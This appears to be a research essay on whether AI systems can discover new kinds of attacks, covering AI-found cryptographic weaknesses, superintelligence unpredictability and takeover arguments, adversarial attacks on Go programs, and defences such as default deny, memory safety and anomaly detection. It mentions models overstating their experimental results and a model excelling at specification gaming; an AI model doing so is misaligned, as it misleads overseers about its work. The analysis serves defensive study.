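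Some old equipment still uses 1024-bit RSA keys. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November the agents found ways to forge signatures and factor the keys with less work. By the standard formula for the best public method, factoring a 1024-bit number takes roughly 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one. The agents worked with human cryptographers, so the results are evidence of what a joint team can do, not what AI can do alone. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

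Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that DeepMind cut the computation needed by a factor of 3.5, and that one forgery takes about four billion queries. If each query had to go to the machine under attack, the forgery would take 46 days at a thousand queries a second. Limiting requests, or setting an alarm for when they rise sharply, would therefore help protect the machine even if its owner had never heard of this attack.

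### The discoveries that remain secret

The potentially most important results are also the hardest to judge. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that tests of unreleased models had led each company, independently of the other, to weaknesses in part of the encryption on which internet security depends. Nobody introduced these weaknesses by a programming mistake. They come from the mathematics itself, so they were there from the start. The companies reported them to the US government and are not publishing their methods.

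Three days earlier, American security agencies had acknowledged discoveries that affect some cryptographic systems in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote them as saying the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Even so, both companies are moving their own systems to newer encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. Moving early is costly, which suggests that they take the weaknesses seriously.

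The secret results are separate from a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography that Anthropic published the same week. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers considered that attack impractical.

The secret weaknesses could amount to a new kind of attack on any system protected only by the affected cryptography. But the newer standards use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Governments had already begun adopting them to guard against quantum computers, so defenders have a replacement ready. Two companies found weaknesses independently, as several groups did with Spectre and Meltdown. If the companies found the same ones, anyone with a similar model may have been able to find them too, which would make them harder to keep secret for long.

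### Where the results fall on the scale of novelty

| Result | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in encryption libraries (Mythos Preview) | Same method, new target | Familiar programming mistakes in more programs |
| RSA record of 896 bits | Same method, new target | Existing software, on faster hardware and a larger number |
| Criminals' zero-day | Variant | A familiar mistake about trust |
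| Seven-round AES | Variant | An improvement to a long line of similar attacks |
| 1024-bit RSA | Variant | Cheaper ways to do what was already possible in principle |
| Espionage campaign of 2025 | Recombination at most | Known steps, with an AI agent linking them |
| HTTP Terminator working alone | Variant, or new technique for the best ideas | New methods within a known class of attack |
| HAWK | New technique | Use of a symmetry that nobody had exploited |
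| Shared-Parser Confusion | New technique | A new class of flaw, found by Kettle and the system together |
| Secret weaknesses of December 2026 | Unknown, possibly new kind | No published method to compare with earlier ones |

A stricter judge could downgrade the HAWK attack to recombination, since earlier mathematicians had worked out what such a symmetry would allow. HAWK also protects nobody yet, so the attack does not defeat any defences in use. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026), a paper on AI and breaking ciphers, goes further than most of these gradings and states that agents already move beyond routine recombination to new attack techniques.

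None of the published results clearly reaches the top level. But companies have good reason to keep their most dangerous discoveries secret, so the public record may understate what the best models can do, much as counts of zero-days leave out attacks that nobody detected.

### Only from computing

All of these results come from computing and the mathematics behind it, and most stay within one field. Kettle's system stayed within web security. Mythos Preview used pure mathematics to attack ciphers, as cryptographers routinely do. Some users banned by Anthropic combined software with human persuasion by having Claude help with phishing emails, but that is one of the most familiar combinations in crime. Nobody has published a case in which an AI combined software, logistics and deception into a new kind of attack.

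AI may still be able to do this. Guru and colleagues looked only at accounts that Anthropic had banned for misuse related to computer attacks, so a plot that depended mainly on shipping or bribery might never have entered their data. Researchers also have far fewer ways to study such plots. Kettle could test his ideas on websites whose owners had agreed, and Anthropic could attack a cipher on its own computers, but nobody can responsibly test a plan to sabotage a supply chain by trying it on the public.

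Attacks are also unusually easy to invent in computing. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* points out that an attempt to break a cipher has an exact goal and gives an immediate answer, so an agent can discard bad ideas within hours. It also reports that language models without purpose-built tools stall on hard problems. Kettle's 30,000 ideas would likewise have been nearly useless without an automatic way to find the few that worked. By contrast, the planners of an attack like the one on Hezbollah's pagers can test some of the parts in advance, but they can find out whether the whole chain works only by carrying it out.

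## Would a more capable AI find methods that people cannot imagine?

Human experts could understand the published attacks that AI systems helped find, although confirming one took nearly a month. A more capable system might find methods that nobody would have thought of, or that defenders would not recognise as attacks even if they read the plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case for expecting this in articles for Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI safety.

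### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence, and his editor told him that nobody could write such a story. Yudkowsky uses the term Vingean unpredictability for the idea that nobody can predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, because anyone who could would be just as smart. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as it did by making that move.

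The result of the game is much easier to predict than the moves. Suppose a spectator gives every legal move a probability of being Deep Blue's choice, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks moves at random with those same probabilities. The spectator makes the same predictions about both programs' next moves, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue plays a move the spectator thought unlikely, it has probably found something the spectator missed, while the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

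Yampolskiy (2019) offers a formal proof that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system. People can still predict some of them, as when a chess beginner sees that Deep Blue will take an undefended queen.

Yudkowsky calls a field rich, relative to some mind, if that mind cannot search it for all the best strategies and the field's known laws put no firm limit on what can happen. He thinks almost all real-world problems are rich. Even chess becomes rich if a player can bribe the referee or drug the opponent. He works on the assumption that any superintelligence with a reasonable range of actions has at least a one-in-three chance of having strategies that people cannot anticipate.

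Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if people cannot anticipate its strategies. It also describes a stronger version, in which people would not recognise a strategy as a solution even if they saw it. Someone in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house could have understood a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but would not have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution. A companion article, *Strong uncontainability*, lists some of the facts they would have lacked, such as how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor. For a defender, the equivalent would be an attack plan that looks harmless even to someone who has read all of it.

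Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on the same contrast in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They are confident that people would lose to a superintelligence but much less specific about how. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a critical essay, quotes a passage in which the AI would "invent new kinds of biotechnology (or whatever else it would do)". Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody can test a safety measure against a superintelligence beforehand, so they conclude that such measures must work the first time. According to the book's online resources, its sixth chapter, *We'd Lose*, answers the objection that even a superintelligence would take a long time to develop a decisive technological advantage.

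### Unpredictable moves of a predictable kind

Deep Blue's moves were hard to predict, but all of them were legal chess moves. A spectator could have listed the few dozen moves available in each position and been sure that the next one was on the list. Vingean unpredictability is about which option an agent will choose, and does not show that the agent will discover options nobody knew about. A defender's threat model would still cover an attacker who chose unpredictably but only among known types of attack.

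The case for new kinds of attack therefore depends on rich fields, such as computer security, where nobody has a complete list of options. For example, no specification of what programs can do included Rowhammer's tampering with neighbouring memory.

Tic-tac-toe is at the other extreme. It has only 255,168 possible games, so a computer can check them all, and even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. Greater intelligence doesn't help in a field that people have already fully explored. But Arbital warns that this holds only while the player is limited to the game's legal moves. For example, an AI that could turn its transistors into a radio might reach the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

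A surprising attack may come from a system that is not very capable. *The Evolved Radio and Its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes using an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the best results, to design a circuit that would produce a regular signal. One of the circuits worked by picking up radio waves from nearby computers. The algorithm had no built-in knowledge of electronics, but it surprised two experts because it searched designs that no engineer would have tried. Arbital accepts that less competent systems can be unpredictable for this reason. Defenders could also use a simple search program to look for such attacks before an attacker finds them.

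The air conditioner is a better example of superior knowledge than of superior intelligence. People in the 11th century were about as intelligent as their descendants, but they lacked the knowledge gained from centuries of experiments. *Strong uncontainability* treats this as a reason for concern, since such a large gap opened within one species. But the example also suggests that an AI would need knowledge that nobody else has, and outside mathematics, getting it usually requires experiments. Even with the correct sketch, an 11th-century inventor would have had no compressor, refrigerant or electricity. An attack that required new industries would be slow to prepare and hard to hide.

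When people understand a field well enough, they can also rule out some methods for even an arbitrarily intelligent agent. The same article gives the example of turning lead into gold with ordinary chemicals, which chemists can rule out. Defenders can rule out the least in the fields people understand least, such as the article's example of human psychology, where past discoveries of how to exploit people have often been surprising.

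### Can anyone test the claim?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, object that no evidence could refute Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. They argue that a theory about superintelligence is "functionally unfalsifiable" unless it makes predictions about earlier systems. They are mainly criticising the claim that advanced AI would have alien motives, but their objection also applies to claims about invention. If someone claims that an AI will use a method nobody can imagine, no list of methods and defences can prove them wrong, because they can always reply that the real method is not on the list.

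Barnett and colleagues also expect AI to pass through many intermediate stages, which would give people time to notice and correct problems. They think the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems. If that is also true of attacks, defenders should first see weaker examples of any method they could not have imagined.

S.K., a commenter in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, replies that no current model could survive without people or take over from them, so the fact that none has tried tells us little about what a more powerful one would do. By the same reasoning, today's models may produce only attacks that people can understand because they are not yet capable of any other kind. This reply answers one piece of evidence against the theory, but does not make the theory easier to test.

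A better reply is that the theory does make predictions about weaker systems. A program that outperforms experts in a rich field should sometimes win with methods they had rejected or never considered, but not in an exhausted field such as tic-tac-toe. If programs had overtaken people at Go or mathematics only by doing familiar things faster, that would be evidence against Yudkowsky's theory. The opposite claim, that AI will only use methods people already know, is easier to refute because one clear counterexample is enough.

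The intermediate stages may also be short. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in 2022 that researchers were a long way from an AI that could fill in and verify the details of his informal proofs. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that he failed to imagine models finding the proofs themselves less than five years later.

### Two surprises in Go

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. On its 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, much further in than professionals would normally play in that situation. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake. DeepMind reported that the program's model of human play had put the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won that game, and the match by four games to one.

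Nobody predicted move 37, but anyone could have listed it as a possibility, because only about 325 points on the board were still empty. Players also knew this type of move, though they had learned not to use it in that place. AlphaGo had found that it worked there, and professionals came to appreciate it during the same game. The move was unpredictable in Vinge's sense, but it was far less foreign to players than an air conditioner would have been to people in the 11th century. Lee, the weaker player in the match, surprised AlphaGo in the fourth game and won it with a move to which AlphaGo had also given about a one in 10,000 chance.

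The second case is more like an attack. KataGo is a free Go program that plays better than any human. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played Go so badly that amateurs could beat it. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, and KataGo did not detect the danger to the ring until it was too late to save it. One strong amateur learned the method and won 14 out of 15 games against a leading Go program without help from a computer.

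KataGo had become strong by playing against itself and had no protection against positions that a strong player would never allow. The trick was a new kind of attack for KataGo on the five-level scale of novelty, because its only defence was its skill at ordinary play. A narrow system limited to Go discovered the trick.

The discovery did not lead to a lasting fix. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three remedies: training KataGo on examples of the losing pattern, training it repeatedly against new adversaries, and using a different neural network design. Some of these stopped the original attack, but newly trained adversaries beat all three. Most of the reliable new attacks were variants of the same ring pattern. The defenders knew about this kind of attack and still could not protect against it, even in a game with fixed rules and perfect records.

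### Proofs that experts did not expect

3-SAT is the famous computer science problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each of *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The obvious method is to try all 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that for some constant *c* greater than zero, every method needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps. Many results about the difficulty of other problems depended on this hypothesis.

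In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal model found the core method on 16 October with no human input, after producing 14 million tokens (fragments of text). Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog that Fortnow shares with Bill Gasarch, gives the OpenAI bound. The exponential part of the running time is 2 raised to a power proportional to

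*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*)

The fraction to the right of *n* eventually falls below any constant *c*, which refutes the hypothesis, but it falls extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and no other constants, it is 0.75 when *n* is 2<sup>64</sup> and 0.5 when *n* is 2<sup>256</sup>. The method becomes useful only for even larger problems. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and conditions. The observable universe has only about 2<sup>266</sup> atoms. The refutation therefore overturned a belief experts had held for decades, but it gave attackers nothing they could use.

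The result was surprising, but people could understand it. Two researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the announcement, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports another simplification a month later.

Other AI results in mathematics are similar. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes an AI result against a conjecture that experts had believed. The model used existing mathematical tools, but apparently nobody had applied them to that area before. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said that it "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought that people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. In another Scientific American article, Andrew Sutherland predicts that more supposedly hard problems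 will turn out to have easy solutions, because a reputation for difficulty discourages people from trying. AI has an advantage in such cases because it will work on ideas that experts have dismissed. James Kettle made a similar mistake to those experts when he first dismissed a web attack that later worked.

The closest parallel to the air conditioner is a method for multiplying very large numbers. Most experts thought that the number of steps needed to multiply two *n*-digit binary numbers could not grow more slowly than *n* log *n*, the rate of the algorithm that David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published in 2021. An AI-written paper released in October 2026 improved on that rate very slightly, with log *n* raised to the power 1 − 2<sup>−182</sup>. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, reports that the new method builds directly on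 the 2021 algorithm. He is one of very few people who understand that algorithm in detail, but after two weeks of hard work he understood only a small fraction of the AI-written paper.

At first Harvey could not follow even the explanations from Claude Fable 5.1, a general model that appeared to absorb the whole paper in minutes. He kept asking questions until he understood enough to find the result plausible. A defender might have the same difficulty with an AI-designed attack and would need similar help. But Harvey did not need to get this help from the system that made the discovery, and the model that helped him did not need to act on its own.

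These successes were selected from a much larger set of attempts. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of solutions to 372 major open problems and reports that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, so it must have failed on more than 3,300 others. Fortnow also believes that settling whether P equals NP, the field's most famous question, will require new techniques that AI will not find on its own, though such predictions are risky, as his own record shows.

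### An enzyme system and a training method

Biology provides a more disputed example. CRISPR is a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. If all the agents worked throughout, they worked nearly 20,000 hours in total, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does.

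*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, but he suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them.

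The dispute affects who gets credit for the discovery more than whether people could have imagined it. If Mestre is right that the findings match, people had already made the discovery. If he is wrong, the agents still found a relative of a known system by searching existing records, which is better evidence of speed and persistence than of an idea people could not have had.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tested originality more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked models to invent an AI training method that worked as well as one people had recently developed, which the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 only 2%, even though the experiments cost thousands of dollars. Both models also overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and their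 results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent because they already knew about the human method.

These models failed in computing, where AI is supposed to be strongest, and some were from the same generation as the models that were finding new attacks. Their failure shows that the ability to solve famous problems does not carry over evenly to all research, even in neighbouring fields. It does not show that the models cannot invent, because they were compared with a single method that people had already selected for its success.

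### Did the systems join fields?

In the cases above, depth in one field mattered more than the ability to combine several.

| Case | Breadth | How the system could check its ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Move 37 | Go only | Games against itself |
| Attack on KataGo | Go only | Games against a copy of its target |
| 3-SAT | Several branches of mathematics and computer science | Mathematical proof, which a computer then checked |
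| Multiplication | Mainly one specialist topic | Mathematical proof |
| Enzyme system | Mainly the study of DNA | Comparison with recorded sequences, but laboratory work to learn its function |
| Epoch AI's test (failed) | Machine learning only | Training experiments, at a substantial cost |

The 3-SAT result is the best evidence that broad knowledge helps a model find new methods. The 92 references in Anthropic's paper include work on octonions (an eight-dimensional number system) and on tensors (grids of numbers in many dimensions), so the model probably borrowed ideas from distant parts of mathematics. A general model has read about these subjects, which makes such borrowing easier. But they all belong to mathematics, so a system trained only on mathematics could in principle have made the same connection. Nobody has published a comparison that would show how much the model's wider knowledge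 contributed.

The Go programs could only play Go, and they still surprised experts. None of these results required a system to combine different fields, such as software with shipping or biology with persuasion. They therefore support the claim that AI can find unexpected methods much more strongly than the claim that generality makes this possible.

### Why feedback matters

A system that produces mostly bad ideas can still find good ones if it can reject the bad ones quickly and reliably. Suppose a system produces a million ideas and one in 10,000 works, which gives 100 good ideas and 999,900 bad ones. If its check accepts every good idea but also one bad idea in 100, about 10,000 bad ideas will pass, and only about 1% of the accepted ideas will work. If the check instead accepts only one bad idea in a million, about 99% of the accepted ideas will work, even though the ideas are no more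 original.

Go and mathematics have good checks. The score settles who won a game, and software such as Lean can verify every step of a proof written in the right form. Much of computer security is nearly as easy to check, since an attacker can try an exploit repeatedly on a private copy of a program. The check still has to measure the right thing. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* set models the task of training a small image-recognition network to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible. As the title indicates, Fable excelled both at the task and at specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Feedback is also not sufficient, since the models in Epoch AI's test could run experiments and still failed.

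By contrast, the only complete test of a plan that depends on people, institutions and physical events may be the attack itself. An AI could try to simulate the plan instead, but some systems magnify small errors too quickly for this to work. AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* shows how the ball's collisions with the round pins turn a tiny difference in its path into a larger one. If each bounce multiplies the error by ten, an initial error of a millionth of a millimetre grows to a millimetre after six bounces and to ten centimetres after eight. Measuring the ball's starting position ten times more precisely would then make only one more bounce predictable. Greater intelligence cannot remove this limit, because the predictor lacks precise enough information about the starting position.

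Chaos mainly rules out long plans that leave no room for correction. AI Impacts notes that people can often predict the statistics of chaotic motion even when they cannot predict its details. An attacker may not need the details, and can adjust a plan as events unfold. Institutions also make some behaviour very regular, such as the route of a delivery or the working hours of an office.

Some activities outside computing also provide fast feedback. A fraudster can send thousands of slightly different messages and see within hours which ones people answer. There are also many ways to exploit human psychology, so outside computing, AI will probably first surprise defenders with new methods of online deception. Trading on electronic markets is similar. Someone trying to sabotage a supply chain or deceive a government gets far fewer attempts, and each one takes longer.

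In computing, AI will therefore probably find more methods that experts have not imagined. The evidence so far suggests that the system that finds them need not be general, and that experts will usually be able to understand the methods afterwards, sometimes with an AI's help. But this may take weeks, which is too long if an attacker uses the method first.

Outside computing, the claim that AI will invent new kinds of attack is still mostly a forecast. Such attacks are possible even without the feedback of a full rehearsal. The planners of the September 2001 hijackings and the pager attack managed without one by relying mostly on proven steps. An AI with no better feedback would have the same reason to do so, and its surprises in these fields are therefore more likely to be new combinations of known methods than techniques people cannot imagine.

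## Can a defence stop a kind of attack nobody predicted?

Many ordinary safeguards work without anyone knowing what the attack will be. A bank vault, for example, keeps out thieves even if the bank doesn't know their plans. A new kind of attack is most dangerous to defenders who rely on recognising attacks. According to the first premise of the argument for general AI, every narrow tool has this weakness, because it covers only the types of attack its builders anticipated.

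### Listing what is bad or what is good

Marcus Ranum, a firewall designer, notes in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005) that a typical antivirus program of the time recognised more than 75,000 viruses, while he had about 30 legitimate programs on his computer. He calls listing known threats "enumerating badness", and would rather list the 30 programs and let nothing else run. Engineers call this default deny, because it forbids everything the owner has not approved. The opposite, default permit, allows everything nobody has forbidden.

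A list of threats goes out of date whenever somebody writes a new virus, which happened hundreds of times a month by the estimates Ranum cites, but a list of approved programs changes only when the owner wants to add a program. A virus that nobody has seen before is not on the approved list, so it does not run.

Ranum applied the same principle to a bank's website. The bank wanted to divert known attacks to a dead end, but he persuaded it to divert every request that did not match a complete list of correctly formed addresses. He reports that the site "has withstood the test of time quite well", though this is a consultant's account of his own work, with no similar site for comparison.

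Few organisations go this far, because default deny requires them to know what their staff need. Executives told Ranum that their networks were too complicated. He had little sympathy, but a large company may use thousands of programs, and every program blocked by mistake stops somebody from working. A narrow AI could help by observing which programs each department uses and drafting the list of allowed programs, but it would include an intruder's program if that was already running at the time.

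Default deny is weak against attacks that use only approved things. Hezbollah had approved its pagers. A fraudster who persuades an accountant to pay a false invoice uses the company's own payment system.

### Removing a whole class of flaws

Another approach is to remove the flaws that attacks depend on. In the programming languages C and C++, programmers must make sure that a program uses only the memory it should. A memory-safe language such as Rust automates most of this work. Before the program runs, Rust's compiler rejects code that might use a piece of memory after giving it up. While the program runs, it checks that each position in a list exists before reading or writing there, and stops if it does not. These checks block memory errors whatever an attacker hoped to do with them.

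*Zero Day Attacks* (Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju, 2026) found that memory corruption accounted for about 71% of the 380 zero-days on Project Zero's list. The share was about 35% in Google's broader count for 2025.

The best measurements of what memory-safe languages achieve come from Google's Android operating system. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 memory-safety flaws fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time. Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 such flaws per million lines. In roughly 5 million lines of Rust, Google's engineers found one (0.2 per million lines), and they fixed it before release.

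A rate based on a single flaw is very uncertain. If flaws occur independently, the 95% interval runs from about 0.005 to 1.1 per million lines, but even the upper figure is about 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. Part of the difference may be because people have had much longer to find flaws in the older code. The figure that fell below 20% is a share of all vulnerabilities, so it also depends partly on how many flaws of other types Google found.

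Memory-safe code can stop a new attack technique that depends on an old type of flaw. The FORCEDENTRY attack on iPhones, for example, used a new method but began with an ordinary memory error in the software that opened an image. If Apple had used a version of that software written in a memory-safe language, the attack would have failed at that step.

Rust does not prevent logic errors, such as the mistaken trust that let criminals skip the second step of a login. It also assumes that the hardware stores data correctly, an assumption that Rowhammer broke. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things that the compiler cannot check. Vander Stoep reports that a separate safeguard in Android's memory system would have made the one flaw in the Rust code impossible to exploit.

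### Limiting what an intruder can reach

Some defences assume that an attack will succeed and limit what it can achieve. The principle of least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions their job requires. Network isolation applies the same idea to connections. If a company has 1,000 computers on one open network, an intruder on any of them can try to reach the other 999. If the company divides them into 20 isolated groups of 50, the intruder can reach only the other 49 in the group, however they got into the first.

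The benefit of splitting a program into compartments with separate permissions is harder to measure than the benefit of Rust, because contained intrusions rarely become public. Ranum points to Postfix and Qmail, two mail programs that were split up this way and had had remarkably few security bugs. Designers who went to that effort were probably also careful programmers, so the compartments may not be the only reason for the low number of bugs.

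Isolating a computer from the internet doesn't protect it if malware can reach it another way. The Stuxnet worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian nuclear equipment that had no internet connection. Somebody probably carried it in on a USB stick.

A barrier can also create a new danger. After the attacks of September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that passengers cannot force open. These doors protect the controls whatever a hijacker plans to do, but they rest on the assumption that the danger is in the cabin. In 2015, a co-pilot of the German airline Germanwings locked the captain out of the cockpit and crashed the plane, killing all 150 people on board.

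### Defences against an unknown disease

Vaccines and most diagnostic tests work against particular diseases, so somebody has to identify the disease first. Clean indoor air does not have this limitation. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light remove or inactivate airborne germs of almost any species. In the Wells–Riley model, which engineers use to estimate airborne infection, the chance that someone in a room becomes infected is

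1 − e<sup>−*d*/*c*</sup>

Here *d* is the number of infectious doses the person would inhale at a standard supply of clean air, and *c* is the actual supply as a multiple of that standard. If *d* is 0.5, the chance of infection is 39% at the standard supply and 12% at four times that supply. For a much more infectious disease, with *d* equal to 5, the same improvement only reduces the chance from 99% to 71%.

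Results are less consistent in real buildings than in the model, because people can also infect each other elsewhere, such as on a school bus. Ultraviolet lamps in Philadelphia schools seemed to reduce measles greatly in the early 1940s, but later trials in other places found much weaker effects.

Respirators also work without anyone identifying the germ, because they filter particles physically. An N95 respirator must stop at least 95% of test particles of about the size hardest to catch. Some air leaks around the edges, so American workplace rules assume that a properly fitted respirator cuts exposure to a tenth. Neither clean air nor respirators would do much against a disease that spreads through food or insect bites.

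Metagenomic sequencing can detect a disease that nobody has seen before. A laboratory reads all the genetic material in a sample and compares it with known organisms, instead of testing for one of them. Scientists identified the virus that causes Covid-19 this way before a test for it existed, but their samples came from hospital patients, and the virus was already spreading. Looking for an unknown virus in sewage could give an earlier warning, but it takes a lot of sequencing. If one fragment in ten million came from the virus, a laboratory that read a billion fragments would find about 100. Somebody would then have to recognise that the fragments came from something dangerous, which is harder if they resemble nothing known.

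### What does a security proof cover?

A mathematical proof can also stop attacks nobody has thought of, but it covers only the model that the mathematicians analysed. The best-known example of this limit is WPA2, the standard that has protected most Wi-Fi networks since the mid-2000s.

The first part of WPA2 is a handshake, in which a device and a Wi-Fi access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh secret key. In the second part, they encrypt their traffic with that key and number the packets so that the same key and number never occur together twice. If the same pair did recur, two packets would be encrypted in the same way, and someone who compared them could begin to decrypt them.

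In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues proved that the handshake keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both parties, even if an attacker alters or replays messages. Other researchers had proved that the encryption is secure as long as the numbers never repeat.

In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack in which someone within radio range gets a device to reinstall a key it is already using. This resets the packet counter, so packet numbers repeat and the attacker can read the traffic. Vanhoef was looking at code he had read many times before when he wondered what would happen if the device installed the key twice.

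Both proofs are still correct. Changhua He and colleagues had not modelled the step in which a device installs the key, so no theorem limited how often a device could install it. The proofs about encryption relied on the numbers used with a key not repeating. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Falling through the KRACKs* (Cryptography Engineering, 2017) that people had examined each part closely but apparently nobody had examined the two together.

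KRACK was a new kind of attack that could expose Wi-Fi traffic protected only by WPA2. Many websites also encrypted their traffic, which gave visitors a second layer of protection, although attackers could sometimes get around it. Software updates fixed the flaw by preventing devices from installing the same key more than once, so no new standard was needed.

*Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, a post by Galois, which sells this type of verification, argues that the proofs should have shown reviewers where to look, because they marked off the areas that were already safe. It also warns that researchers encourage complacency when they claim to have "proved this protocol secure" without explaining what they proved. A narrow tool could help by listing each proof's assumptions and checking whether any other part of the system guarantees them.

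A more recent experiment shows how much a proof can achieve within its limits. Ten AI agents wrote a file-compression program in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. They proved that compressing and then decompressing any file smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent spent a weekend in April 2026 attacking a copy of the program with the proofs removed. In more than 105 million automated tests, the agent found no memory errors in the program's own code, partly because Lean is memory-safe. It did find two bugs in code that the proofs didn't cover. One was in the part that opens archives, and the other was in the supporting software that every Lean program relies on.

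The software that checks proofs can also be wrong. Openwall (2026) reports that in July somebody published a false proof about a famous mathematical problem, and both Lean's checker and an independent one accepted it. Another programmer traced this to a bug three days later. Such bugs matter most when the proof comes from somebody who might want a false proof to be accepted.

Proofs about large systems are much harder. *Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification* (2026) describes formal proof as essential for well-defined parts of a computer chip but rarely enough for the whole. The number of possible states doubles with each bit of memory, so engineers must simplify the model, and each simplification adds another assumption.

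### Alarms for anything unusual

Anomaly detection, which flags unusual activity, needs no list of attacks. But attacks are rare, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that one event in a million is an attack, and that the detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events. In a million events it will raise about one real alarm and 1,000 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

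0.99 / (0.99 + 0.001 × 999,999) ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. People who neglect this effect commit what statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. A better detection rate would hardly help, since even perfect detection would add only 0.01 of a real alarm. The false alarm rate matters far more:

| Harmless events wrongly flagged | False alarms per million events | Share of alarms that are real |
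|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 50% |

Stefan Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through a milder case, a small office with two intrusions among 100,000 events a day. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms would be real. He cites studies of power stations and factories suggesting that operators stop trusting an alarm long before so many of its warnings are false. He also notes that an intruder could gradually train a detector to accept hostile activity as normal.

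The calculation treats each event separately, which is too pessimistic if an intruder sets off several alarms. If the defender acts only when two detectors both raise an alarm, and their errors are independent, about one harmless event in a million would set off both, and about half of the joint alarms would be real. In practice the errors are rarely independent, because a software update can change activity across a whole network enough to set off both detectors.

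A defender could also have a language model investigate each alarm before a person sees it. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested several models on 100 alarms, half of them caused by real attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised all 50 attacks and 46 of the 50 false alarms. If it dismissed the same share (92%) of the 1,000 false alarms above, 80 would still remain for each real attack.

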